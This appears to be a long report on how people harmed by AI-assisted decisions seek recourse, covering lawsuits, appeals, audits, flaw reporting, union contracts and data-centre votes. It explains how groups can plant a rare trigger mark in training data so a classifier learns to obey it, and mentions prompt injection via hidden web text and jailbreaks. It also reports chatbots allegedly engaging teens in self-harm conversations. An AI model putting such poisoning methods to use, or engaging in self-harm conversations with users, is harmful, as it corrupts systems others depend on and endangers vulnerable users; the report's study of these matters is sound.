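A supplier's bias test would give the same result in all three cases. A municipality that chose the third option would nominally have a human decision-maker but very little oversight. It could prevent some of this by requiring, before signing the contract, that recruiters can edit scores and that scores from outside assessors are labelled.

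Three months after the assessment, the municipality had added formal checkpoints and new record-keeping to its hiring process. The study did not measure any hiring decisions, so it shows where mistakes could get through but not how often they do. Brännström co-owns the auditing firm that was paid for the assessment.

### Lighter duties or stricter enforcement?

Businesses say that such duties cost too much for what they achieve. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argues in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that parts of Colorado's October draft go beyond the law and are unworkable. The final rules would arrive shortly before companies had to follow them, and the state had published no cost estimate. The attorney general has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw points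 out that this promise isn't binding. He wants companies to have at least 12 months to prepare, or a staged start beginning with the most important duties, such as human review.

Even Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored Colorado's 2024 law, now calls it "pretty aggressive", according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). The cost argument is strongest for small organisations. Zweifel-Keegan explains that Colorado's new law has no exemption for size and also covers nonprofits. California's rules, which start on the same day, apply only to businesses that are large or handle a lot of personal data.

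California's rules are also lighter in that they don't apply if a person who understands the output analyses it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. This gives companies a reason to employ real reviewers. But each company will be the first to judge whether its reviewers meet the test, and the experiments suggest that many who appear to meet it would still follow a biased recommendation, so California could end up with the same uncertainty as New York.

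Unlike the Chamber, consumer groups want Colorado to strengthen its draft rules. EPIC, a digital privacy group, and two others urged the state to do so in October. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute agrees that deployers should assess the risks of their own uses of AI, but argues that companies lack the independence and some of the expertise to do this alone. It proposes bringing in outsiders who know about the harm in question.

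Most employers in New York never visibly took on their duties, so I don't think the city's experience shows that the duties were too heavy. Larger fines would not have helped much while nobody could tell whom the law covered. The law could instead require every large employer to file a short yearly statement that names any software it uses to score applicants and, if it claims to be exempt, gives the reason. This would add little work, because employers already have to decide whether they are exempt. Publishing the statements and the audits in one place would also spare applicants a 30-minute search.

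Some employers would leave AI tools out of their reports. New York City has this problem with its own departments. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the city relies on its departments to say which AI tools they use. Officials would therefore still have to inspect a sample of the employers that report having no AI tools.

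## What can a person do about a decision made with AI?

Even a deployer that carries out all its duties will get some cases wrong, and the person affected may then have to get the mistake corrected. This usually takes five steps:

1. Notice: the person learns that AI played a part in the decision.
2. Reasons: someone explains why the decision went against them.
3. Contesting: they appeal, complain or sue, usually before a deadline.
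4. Reconsideration: a person with the authority to change the decision looks at the case again.
5. Remedy: they get the treatment, the refund, a fresh look at their application, or compensation.

People can sometimes skip steps. In the triage example, a patient whose pain is getting worse can tell the nurse, who may move her up the queue within minutes even if neither of them knows how the software ranked her. An emergency leaves no time for anything more formal. The full sequence suits slower decisions about money, jobs or planned treatment. People can often appeal those without knowing that AI was involved, but then nobody may connect their case with the many others caused by the same fault.

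### How many people appeal

Some of the best figures on how many people drop out come from Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans that cover 33 million mostly older Americans at the US government's expense. Nearly all members need their insurer's approval before some kinds of treatment, such as a stay in a nursing facility. The shares below come from *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research group, and the numbers of appeals are calculated from them.

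| Stage in 2024 | Number | Share of the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Requests decided | 52.8 million | |
| Denied in full or in part | 4.1 million | 7.7% |
| Denials appealed | About 470,000 | 11.5% |
| Appeals won in full or in part | About 380,000 | 80.7% |

Patients and their doctors did not appeal about 3.6 million denials. Many of those denials were probably correct, since people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. But if even one in four was wrong, that would be about 900,000 mistakes, more than twice as many as the appeals corrected. Patients who won their appeals still had to wait longer for care.

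Newer figures cover only the largest insurers. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 they denied 12% of non-urgent requests and reversed 67% of the denials that people appealed. KFF weighted these rates by each insurer's membership because insurers did not have to publish how many requests they received. The rise from 7.7% to 12% is therefore not good evidence that insurers became stricter. Insurers also did not have to publish how many people appealed.

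Insurers use AI to review requests, but these figures don't show what part it played because insurers report only what they decided, not how. Federal rules require a doctor or other suitable professional to review a denial on medical grounds, so even a denial that began with software should have a person's approval. Some insurers may use AI mainly to approve simple requests quickly. A bill in Congress would make the plans report how many requests they approved or denied with the help of such technology.

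The high success rate of appeals doesn't show how often AI is wrong, either. Families who sued the insurer UnitedHealth in 2023 alleged that its tool for predicting how long patients need nursing care had a 90% error rate, based on the success of about nine in ten appeals. But the few people who appeal are not a random sample. Some also win because their doctor sends a document that was missing the first time, so the original reviewer, human or machine, may have judged correctly from the original file. KFF also found that more than eight in ten appeals succeeded in every year from 2019 to 2024, so the rate was already high before insurers could have used today's AI.

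### The right to reasons in Europe

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people extra rights when a company or public body makes an important decision about them "solely" by automated means. They can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved, have a person intervene, give their side and contest the result. Two rulings by the EU's top court have made it harder for companies and public bodies to avoid these rights.

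The first case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A bank refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and it described its method in general terms but kept the weight of each factor secret. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. On that view, SCHUFA did not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it had not calculated it. In December 2023 the court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

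The second ruling concerned what the explanation must contain. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court found in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not told her enough. The city of Vienna had to enforce that decision but declined to, and she went to court again.

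In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a customer whose credit was assessed automatically was entitled to an explanation that would let her understand and challenge the decision (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025). Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* explains that a company must describe the procedure and principles it used but need not hand over the algorithm. A complicated formula would not be enough, because few customers could use it. The court suggested that a company might explain how different personal data would have changed the result. For example, a customer who learns that she would have passed with two more years at her address can check whether the agency has her address history right.

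A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. This helps people who can't judge whether a claim of secrecy is genuine, but it adds another procedure, and the Austrian customer had already spent more than five years on a dispute about a €10 contract.

The word "solely" still limits these rights. If a bank employee studies the whole application and treats the score as one factor among several, the GDPR's special rules don't apply. A company might add a reviewer who nearly always accepts the score. The experiments on human oversight suggest such a reviewer would catch few mistakes. This tactic is probably riskier legally since the SCHUFA ruling, because a court can look at how much the decision really depended on the score.

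### Three government systems that people took to court

An explanation may help a person correct a single decision, but people in the Netherlands, Michigan and Australia challenged the systems themselves. Michigan's and Australia's systems followed fixed rules and did not need machine learning, but they show what can happen when software makes the same mistake thousands of times.

The Dutch government used System Risk Indication (SyRI), mainly in poorer neighbourhoods, to combine records on matters such as benefits, taxes and housing and flag people who might be committing fraud. Civil liberties groups and others sued in 2018. The government would not reveal how the risk model worked, and in February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because outsiders could not check the system. The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended.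 The claimants did not have to find someone the system had wrongly flagged, which would have been difficult because the government did not routinely tell people they had been flagged.

Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS in October 2013. MiDAS looked for mismatches in people's records and could find them guilty of fraud without an employee examining the case. The agency then demanded the benefits back, with penalties of up to four times the amount, and took money from wages and tax refunds. It sent many of its questions to online accounts that people no longer checked, and treated a lack of reply as a reason to find fraud. When the state later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that MiDAS had made alone, it reversed 93% of them.

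People first sued in federal court in April 2015, and later that year the state stopped letting the computer decide alone. Compensation took much longer. A separate group sued for damages in September 2015, and the state spent years arguing that the group had sued too late and could not claim money for a violation of the state constitution. The state agreed to pay $20 million in 2022, but some people had gone bankrupt by the time a judge approved the settlement in January 2024.

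Australia's Robodebt system expanded in 2016. It took a welfare recipient's yearly income from tax records, divided it evenly across 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and truthfully reported no income while unemployed for the other half. The system would average her yearly income of A$26,000 to A$1,000 a fortnight and calculate that she had failed to report A$13,000 while on benefits. She would then have to prove otherwise, perhaps with payslips from an employer that had since closed.

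From 2017, some tribunal members ruled in individual appeals that this averaging could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal these rulings, but it kept using the method. Tribunal decisions at that level were not published, so other recipients did not learn of them. In February 2019 lawyers at Victoria Legal Aid, a public service, took a nurse's case to the Federal Court. The government then cancelled her debt, so the court had little left to decide. The lawyers brought a second case for Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had taken. In November 2019 the government stopped relying on averaging alone and conceded that Amato's debt was unlawful.

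The government later refunded or cancelled about A$1.7 billion in debts for more than 400,000 people, most of whom had never gone to court. In 2021 a judge approved a further A$112 million in compensation from a class action, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

### Does a supplier answer for its customers' decisions?

Michigan and Australia could each end their system with one decision, but a hiring tool may have thousands of customers, each with its own settings. A rejected applicant who sues one employer doesn't change how the others use it. Derek Mobley instead sued the supplier, Workday, in February 2023. Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and got none of them. One employer rejected him less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m.

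Workday argued that it only sells software and that its customers make the decisions. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 but let him try again, and in July she allowed the main part of his new complaint to proceed. Her July opinion, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), explains that US discrimination laws apply to an employer's "agent" as well as to the employer. A supplier may be an agent if employers have handed it part of their traditional work, such as rejecting applicants. A spreadsheet company is not an agent just because an employer uses its product to sort applicants by age, since the spreadsheet takes no part in choosing whom to hire.

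At the hearing, the judge asked about a supplier that knowingly sells employers a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, when the employers don't know it does. Workday's lawyer accepted that a claim of intentional discrimination against an employer would succeed only if the employer knew. If the supplier weren't liable either, it appeared that nobody would be. The EU court was worried about the same kind of gap in the SCHUFA case. In both cases, one company produced a score and another acted on it, so each could say the other was responsible.

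In these early rulings, the judge assumed that Mobley's allegations were true, and no court has found that Workday's tools discriminate. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the judge gave preliminary approval in May 2025 for other applicants to join the age claim. In 2026 Workday argued that the federal age law doesn't protect job applicants from tools that disadvantage older people unintentionally, but the judge refused to dismiss the claim on that ground, HR Dive reports. In June she also let claims under California law go ahead, even for applicants who live and applied for jobs outside the state, because the plaintiffs allege that Workday built and ran the tools from California (Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*).

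More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up this group and to refuse a class action on race, sex, age and disability, which it says could cover millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), which draws on the court filings, explains that members of the age group must have been scored, sorted, ranked or screened by Workday's AI. Workday argues that there is "no evidence" of this for the overwhelming majority. If that's true, it is partly because employers seldom tell applicants when software scores them, so people who never got notice are struggling to prove that they have a case.

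Workday also points out that 112 employers had switched on one of the disputed features and nearly 500 had not, yet applicants report the same rejections and silence from both groups. This is weak evidence that the tools are fair. Most applicants for most jobs get a rejection or no answer, so their accounts would be much the same whether or not the tool was biased. A useful test would compare how often the tools favoured older and younger applicants with similar qualifications. According to Workday, the data in the case don't include applicants' ages, though an expert might be able to estimate some from graduation dates.

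The judge will hear both requests on March 9, 2027, more than four years after Mobley sued. The case has not yet forced Workday to change its software or pay anyone. If the applicants win, Workday and its competitors will have a strong reason to test their tools for bias across all their customers. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, far more than applicants could sue one by one.

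### Families who sue chatbot developers

When a chatbot harms someone, there may be no decision to appeal. Families have therefore sued under the law on defective products, which can make a company liable for an unsafe design or for failing to warn about a danger.

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot on Character Technologies' app, Character.AI. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement. According to ABC 17 News, the defendants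 also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and the terms were not immediately available.

Character.AI had already barred people under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025. Garcia's lawsuit probably contributed, but it's hard to say how much because the company also faced other lawsuits, a federal inquiry and proposed legislation. The case ended before trial, so no jury decided whether the app was defective, and the next family to sue will have to argue that question from the beginning.

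Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) lists claims for defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. The family alleges that OpenAI used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but didn't use it to block conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). On the day the family sued, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve. It introduced parental controls the following month.

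The number of such cases has grown quickly. In February 2026, a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful death lawsuits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge was assigned (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). By December 1, there were 33 coordinated cases (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). Swift expects the litigation to last for years (*OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). Eight state attorneys general also sued the company in October (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

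Unlike rejected job applicants, these families can often read what the AI wrote. Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died in Lebanon, told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*). The transcripts are evidence of what the product did, though the families still have to show that it helped cause the deaths.

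| System | Time from first lawsuit | Change to the system | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SyRI | About two years to the ruling | Government ended it | None |
| MiDAS | Months to the change; over eight years to an approved settlement | State stopped letting the computer decide alone | $20 million, plus refunds |
| Robodebt | Nine months to the change; over two years to the first approved settlement | Government stopped relying on averaging alone | A$112 million, then A$475 million agreed, plus refunds |
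| Workday's hiring tools | Undecided after more than three and a half years | None ordered | None so far |
| Character.AI | 15 months to the settlement | Company barred minors from open-ended chats during the case | Terms not public |
| ChatGPT (Raine) | Undecided after 15 months | OpenAI added parental controls during the case | None so far |

In the cases that have ended, the system changed before anyone received compensation. But these are famous cases with committed lawyers, so they can't show how often lawsuits fail or how many people never find a lawyer.

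### Does recourse ask too much of the people harmed?

Seeking recourse takes work, and the people who have to do it are often ill, poor or grieving. A Medicare patient may have to organise an appeal from a hospital bed. Under Robodebt, people on low incomes had to find old payslips, while the government only had to send a letter. The experts who rated affected people low on responsibility could reasonably object that relying on appeals gives this work to those least able to do it.

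Complaints can also mislead a hospital about where the problems are. The patients whom the triage tool ranks too low are those who speak little of the local language, and they are among the least likely to complain. If the hospital looked only at complaints, it might wrongly conclude that the tool worked worst for patients with the confidence and free time to make them.

A few people's claims can change a system for everyone, so appeals can be worthwhile even though people appeal only a small share of denials. Amato's case helped hundreds of thousands of Australians who never had to find a lawyer or produce payslips. The people SyRI might have flagged didn't have to do anything either.

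However, this works only if somebody applies the result to the other cases. The Australian government lost individual appeals for more than two years without changing Robodebt, and cancelled the nurse's debt before a court could rule on it. A private settlement can have the same effect. If few people complain, an organisation can often afford to satisfy them all and leave the system as it is.

Some of the work of appealing can also move from the patient to the insurer. When a Medicare Advantage plan rejects an appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Medicaid managed care plans, which cover people on low incomes, and plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace don't have this automatic review. In 2025 large insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid plans and 43% in marketplace plans. KFF notes that the US health department's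 inspector general has suggested insurers may check their denials more carefully when they know an outsider will see them. The three groups of patients differ in age, health and the care they need, so the review may explain only part of the gap.

A regulator could use successful appeals to find mistakes that nobody appealed. In 2024 the insurer Centene reversed 95.5% of the Medicare Advantage denials that people appealed. The regulator could require an insurer with such a high reversal rate to re-examine a random sample of its unchallenged denials and, if many were wrong, to reopen the rest. It would need to know which treatments were denied and whether software had recommended denial. The government plans to require figures for each type of treatment from 2027, but a requirement to report AI's role is still only proposed in a bill before Congress.

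## What can affected groups do together?

A patient who waits too long in an emergency department can't tell whether the triage tool treats everyone like her the same way, but fifty patients who compare their experiences might notice that it does. How much they can change depends largely on whether they control something that a company or hospital needs. Researchers can damage a company's reputation by publishing its error rates, employees can stop working, users can withhold the data that some systems learn from, and voters can refuse permission to build. Patients usually have less to withhold than any of these groups.

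### Audits by outsiders

An outside audit is a test of a system by people who neither made it nor bought it. One of the best known is Gender Shades, a 2017 audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (maker of Face++) that guessed from a photograph whether someone was a man or a woman. Some existing collections of test photographs had as few as 5% darker-skinned faces, so Buolamwini and Gebru used photographs of members of parliaments, 46% of whom had darker skin. The products almost never misclassified lighter-skinned men, but they misclassified about 21% to 35% of darker-skinned women.

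The researchers sent their results to the three companies in December 2017 and named them publicly in February 2018. Buolamwini and Raji repeated the test in August 2018 with two more companies, Amazon and Kairos (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). In the table, the gap is a product's error rate for the group it served worst minus its error rate for the group it served best.

| Company | In the first audit? | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
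|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | No | Unknown | 6.6% | Unknown | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | No | Unknown | 8.7% | Unknown | 31.4 points |

Several details suggest that the audit caused the improvement. All three companies released new versions within about 190 days. Errors fell by 18 to 30 percentage points for darker-skinned women, the group the audit had drawn attention to, and by at most 0.3 points for lighter-skinned men, whose error rates were already low. IBM and Microsoft referred to Gender Shades when they announced their updates. The researchers had not given any company the test photographs, so the companies probably didn't just train their products on them.

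But nobody knows how Amazon and Kairos performed in 2017. They may have improved just as much from a worse start. The researchers also tested only five companies and chose them for particular reasons. They added Amazon to the second test, for example, after reports that police were using its product. Stronger evidence would come from testing more companies, publishing the results for a random half, and then testing them all again.

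The second test was useful even if the first did not cause the changes. IBM had reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own copy of the test, but Buolamwini and Raji measured 17%. IBM had counted only answers that its product gave with at least 99% confidence. A group that is promised a fix therefore needs to repeat its test, because the company may measure success differently.

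Companies may also fix only what outsiders have tested. *Saving Face* (2020) found that Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest gaps in guessing gender, the task on which auditors had publicly tested both companies. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms, many of which check whether two photographs show the same person. The rate of false matches was often 10 to 100 times higher for Asian and African-American faces than for white ones. False matches harmed Rite Aid's customers, and a product that has become better at guessing gender could still make them.

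Efforts to improve face recognition can also harm people. IBM tried to make its training photographs more varied by building a collection from Flickr pictures, without the consent of the people in them. Some people object to face recognition however accurate it is. Campaigners cited Gender Shades in letters asking Amazon to stop selling the technology to police. In June 2020, IBM left the market, and Amazon and Microsoft paused sales to police. These decisions followed nationwide protests over racism in policing, which probably mattered more than the Gender Shades audit from two years earlier.

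An audit can also lead a company to stop using an AI tool. Twitter had a tool that chose which part of a photograph to show in a preview. In 2020, users posted test pictures in which it seemed to prefer white faces. Outside researchers and Twitter's own staff then confirmed a racial bias, according to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), and Twitter went back to showing most pictures whole. The change was easy because the tool did little that users would miss.

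Anyone could upload a picture to Twitter, and any software developer could pay to use the face products, but a patients' association can't sign up for a hospital's triage tool. It could instead write pairs of invented notes about the same symptoms, one long and one short, and ask the hospital to run them through the tool. The hospital or the adapter would have to agree, but the test would be cheap, and a local journalist could ask about a refusal.

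### Reporting flaws to developers

Unlike Buolamwini and Gebru, people who find a fault in an AI system often don't know which company to contact. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 channels through which users and researchers can report AI flaws to developers, security agencies or public databases. Its definition of a flaw includes behaviour that has not yet harmed anyone. These reports are voluntary, whereas some laws require companies to report incidents.

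The channels differed so much that reporting one flaw to everyone who needed to know could mean filling in several forms. One form had 7 fields and another had 53. Only three channels let people report anonymously. Most forms asked for the model's name but not its version or the product in which the person had used it, although developers need those details to reproduce a fault. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even though the same trick often works on several companies' models.

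Few of the channels gave advice about child sexual abuse images. Anyone who saved such an image from Grok as evidence might have broken the law by keeping or sharing it.

As a remedy, the group proposes FLARE-AI, a single form with six required questions. It builds on their 2025 work on flaw disclosure. Three yes-or-no questions at the start determine which other questions appear. A report about child abuse material goes no further, and the person instead gets advice on which authority to contact. People can send any other report to several developers, agencies and databases at once, or just download it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped with the design, and some of the organisations consulted have agreed to receive reports. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether people report more flaws with the form or whether developers fix them sooner.

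Developers have accepted parts of this approach. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) found that no major developer fully protected outside researchers, who could lose their accounts or face legal action for testing a model. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs reporting programmes for other organisations, published a standard promise that developers can voluntarily adopt (HackerOne (2026)). Those that do agree not to sue people who test their systems in good faith, and to support them if someone else sues them. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control of outside testing.

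Some developers pay for reports, but mainly reports about attackers. In mid-2025 Google's programme excluded jailbreaks and Meta's covered only privacy and security problems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025). In March 2026 OpenAI opened a public programme for safety flaws (OpenAI, 2026). It covers, for example, hidden text on a website that takes control of someone's AI agent, if the attack works at least half the time. It also excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI handles through occasional private programmes. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises private programmes because researchers have to apply and sign confidentiality agreements. Anthropic has a private programme that pays up to $35,000. Secrecy makes sense until a dangerous flaw is fixed, but it also lets the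 developer decide whether the public ever hears of the flaw.

A patient with a complaint about triage would get little help from any of these programmes. She doesn't know which model the hospital uses, and a tendency to rank some people too low is not an attack. OpenAI will consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have a clear fix. But the fault may lie in the adapter's instructions, and Longpre and colleagues leave for future work the flaws that pass from one company's product to another's.

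### Bargaining over AI at work

Employees can put limits on AI into a contract that binds their employer. The Writers Guild of America (WGA), the union of US screenwriters, won such limits in 2023 after a 148-day strike (Carpenter, *6 major takeaways from Hollywood writers' new WGA contract*). Members approved the contract with 99% in favour (Michigan Public, 2023). The union negotiated its next contract without a strike, and members approved it in April 2026 by 4,282 votes to 456 (WGA, 2026). Video game performers represented by SAG-AFTRA approved their contract in July 2025 after a strike of nearly 11 months.

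| | Screenwriters, 2023 | Screenwriters, 2026 | Video game performers, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main protection | AI gets no writing credit, and a studio can't make a writer use it | Same as 2023 | A company needs consent to make a digital replica of a performer |
| What the employer must disclose | Whether material it gives a writer came from AI | Also, whether it has licensed writers' work to train commercial generative AI | How it used a replica |
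| Further powers | The union kept its right to object to AI training | The union can ask to discuss a training licence, including payment | Performers can suspend consent to new material during a strike |

The contracts differ because AI threatens the two jobs in different ways. A studio could use AI to write a first draft and pay a writer less to polish it, so the writers' contract protects credit and pay. A game company could record an actor once and generate new lines for years, so the performers' contract is mainly about consent. The right to suspend consent during a strike also protects the union's bargaining power, because otherwise a company could continue production with replicas of the strikers.

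The writers' gains in 2026 were modest. According to the WGA's summary, the union's main aim was to rescue its health fund. The new AI clause gives the union a right to be notified and to have a discussion, so a studio that has licensed thousands of scripts for training could listen and then decline to pay. The clause also doesn't bind an AI developer that trains on scripts without a licence.

Breaches are hard to detect. A writer who receives an outline may suspect that AI wrote it, but no software can reliably prove this from the text. The union can take a claim to an arbitrator. The 2026 contract adds arbitrators and funds audits of the fees writers earn when their work is shown again, but the WGA's summary mentions no similar inspection of how studios use AI. Performers are somewhat better placed because they get reports on the use of their replicas and may recognise their own voice in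 a game, though probably not if a company had blended it with 20 others. Both unions therefore depend heavily on employers to report their own conduct, or on colleagues who are willing to report breaches.

Bargaining could also help people outside the union. Patients would benefit, for example, if nurses won the right to overrule the triage tool without having to justify each decision. But a union acts for its members. Nurses might equally ask for a tool that saves them time but makes more mistakes, and patients would not be represented in the negotiations.

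### Changing the data that people supply

Some systems learn from what their users do, so users can try to change what those systems learn by acting together. In the DeclineNow campaign, US drivers for the delivery company DoorDash urged one another to refuse badly paid orders, hoping its software would raise the offers. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Moritz Hardt, Eric Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) worked out how large a group needs to be for one kind of coordinated change to succeed. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) credits them with the first formal account of such action.

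In their model, a company trains a classifier on data from many people. Suppose it is a freelancing website whose software reads CVs and labels each person with a skill. The members of a group agree to put the same unusual mark in their CVs and to list the same skill. They want the software to learn that the mark goes with the skill, so that it will give that label to anyone who uses the mark later. If the company trains the best possible classifier on the data, then:

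S ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) / α) × Δ × ξ

- S is the group's success: the share of CVs that get the label the group wants once someone adds the mark.
- α (alpha) is the group's share of the training data.
- ξ (xi) is the share of ordinary CVs that already contain the mark.
- Δ (delta) measures how strongly those ordinary CVs point to some other label. It is 0 if the group's label is already the most common one for them, and at most 1.

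In the formula, the group's success depends on how many CVs it supplies relative to the number of ordinary CVs that happen to contain the same mark. In the worst case, where Δ is 1, if one ordinary CV in 1,000 contains the mark, a group that supplies 1% of the data is guaranteed at least 90% success. A group that supplies 0.1% is guaranteed almost none. But if the smaller group picks a mark that appears in only one ordinary CV in 100,000, its guaranteed success rises to 99%. A rare mark can therefore make up for having few members. The full formula subtracts a further amount because real classifiers are imperfect.

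Hardt and colleagues tested the idea on tens of thousands of CVs from a freelancing platform and trained a language model more than 2,000 times with groups of different sizes. Group members inserted an unusual character at regular intervals in their CVs. Marking about 1% of the CVs or fewer was enough to make the model give most marked CVs the label the group had chosen. In a later experiment by Joachim Baumann and Celestine Mendler-Dünner, fans added a song to playlists at carefully chosen positions. With less than 0.01% of the training data, they could get the song recommended up to 40 times as often as similar songs.

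These were simulations in which everyone followed the plan and the company did nothing to stop them. A real company could delete the unusual character before training. To protect privacy, it could also add random noise to the training process, which limits how much a few people's records can affect the model. Members have a reason to let others do the work, since anyone can use the mark once the software has learned it. A second group may also have different aims. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) extends the theory to several groups and finds that the result depends on their sizes and on how closely their aims align.

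Fraudsters could use the same formula to plan how to get past a filter, so a company has good reason to block coordinated changes, whoever is behind them. The freelancers' trick also doesn't make the software fairer, since applicants who don't know the mark may lose work to those who do. A group could instead try to make a classifier ignore a feature such as gender, which Hardt and colleagues also analysed. Patients can't easily do any of this, because nurses write the triage notes, and a patient who gave false symptoms to retrain the software might get the wrong treatment.

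### Voting on data centres

Residents have more direct power over the data centres that run AI, because a company usually needs local permission to build one. On November 3, 2026, US voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The side that wanted limits won 40 of them.

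*Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) covers 41 measures, nine of them non-binding. Voters approved 27 that restricted or opposed data centres, including five full bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month pauses. They rejected 13 that would have helped or endorsed data centres. Some measures set conditions instead of a ban. In Grove City, Ohio, voters must now approve any development that covers more than 50 acres, draws more than 20 megawatts of power or needs more than 500,000 gallons of water a day.

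The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where residents voted 325 to 105 against a measure that would have required an independent review and a public hearing for large projects. Greenwood (2026) notes in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* that the measure would not have affected the large data centre the town had already approved.

Voters were mostly worried about harms near the site. In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026), an organiser in Florida says that utility bills and data centres came up at almost every door. Mahoney also reports that people were concerned about water and air pollution, and that Black communities, where companies are more likely to build, demanded a say in the decision. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) also lists noise and land use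 as concerns.

A ban on data centres can keep noise, exhaust fumes and heavy water use out of a town. It does less to limit electricity bills, because a data centre in the next county may draw on the same grid and push up prices in both places. The company may also move to a place where residents have less time or money to organise, so the pollution could end up affecting poorer people. New bans don't usually close existing data centres, and Ohio, which had 21 of the 41 measures, has more than 200 in operation.

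Votes to ban data centers don't change what AI systems do. In a town with a ban, a triage tool running on a computer in another state would still rank patients as before. Mistaken benefit decisions, biased hiring tools and harmful chatbots don't depend on where the servers are either. A town could address some of those harms by voting on which AI tools its own police, schools and hospitals may buy.

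### Consultation before deployment

Audits, strikes and votes often begin after a company has made its plans. An organisation could instead consult affected people before it introduces a system. The EU AI Act encourages this but doesn't require it. Deployers that must assess a system's effects on people's rights may involve representatives of the groups concerned. Tech Policy Press' *AI audits need a power test not just a fairness score* proposes making their participation compulsory for important public uses. It also proposes that the assessment cover who benefits, how dependent the organisation will be on its supplier, and what it could do without AI.

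A common criticism is that consultation often changes nothing. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), Sherry Arnstein ranked eight ways US authorities involved residents in planning. She put consultation fourth from the bottom and called it a form of tokenism, because officials could collect opinions and then ignore them. Mona Sloane and colleagues similarly warned in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020) that companies can use participation to make an AI project look legitimate.

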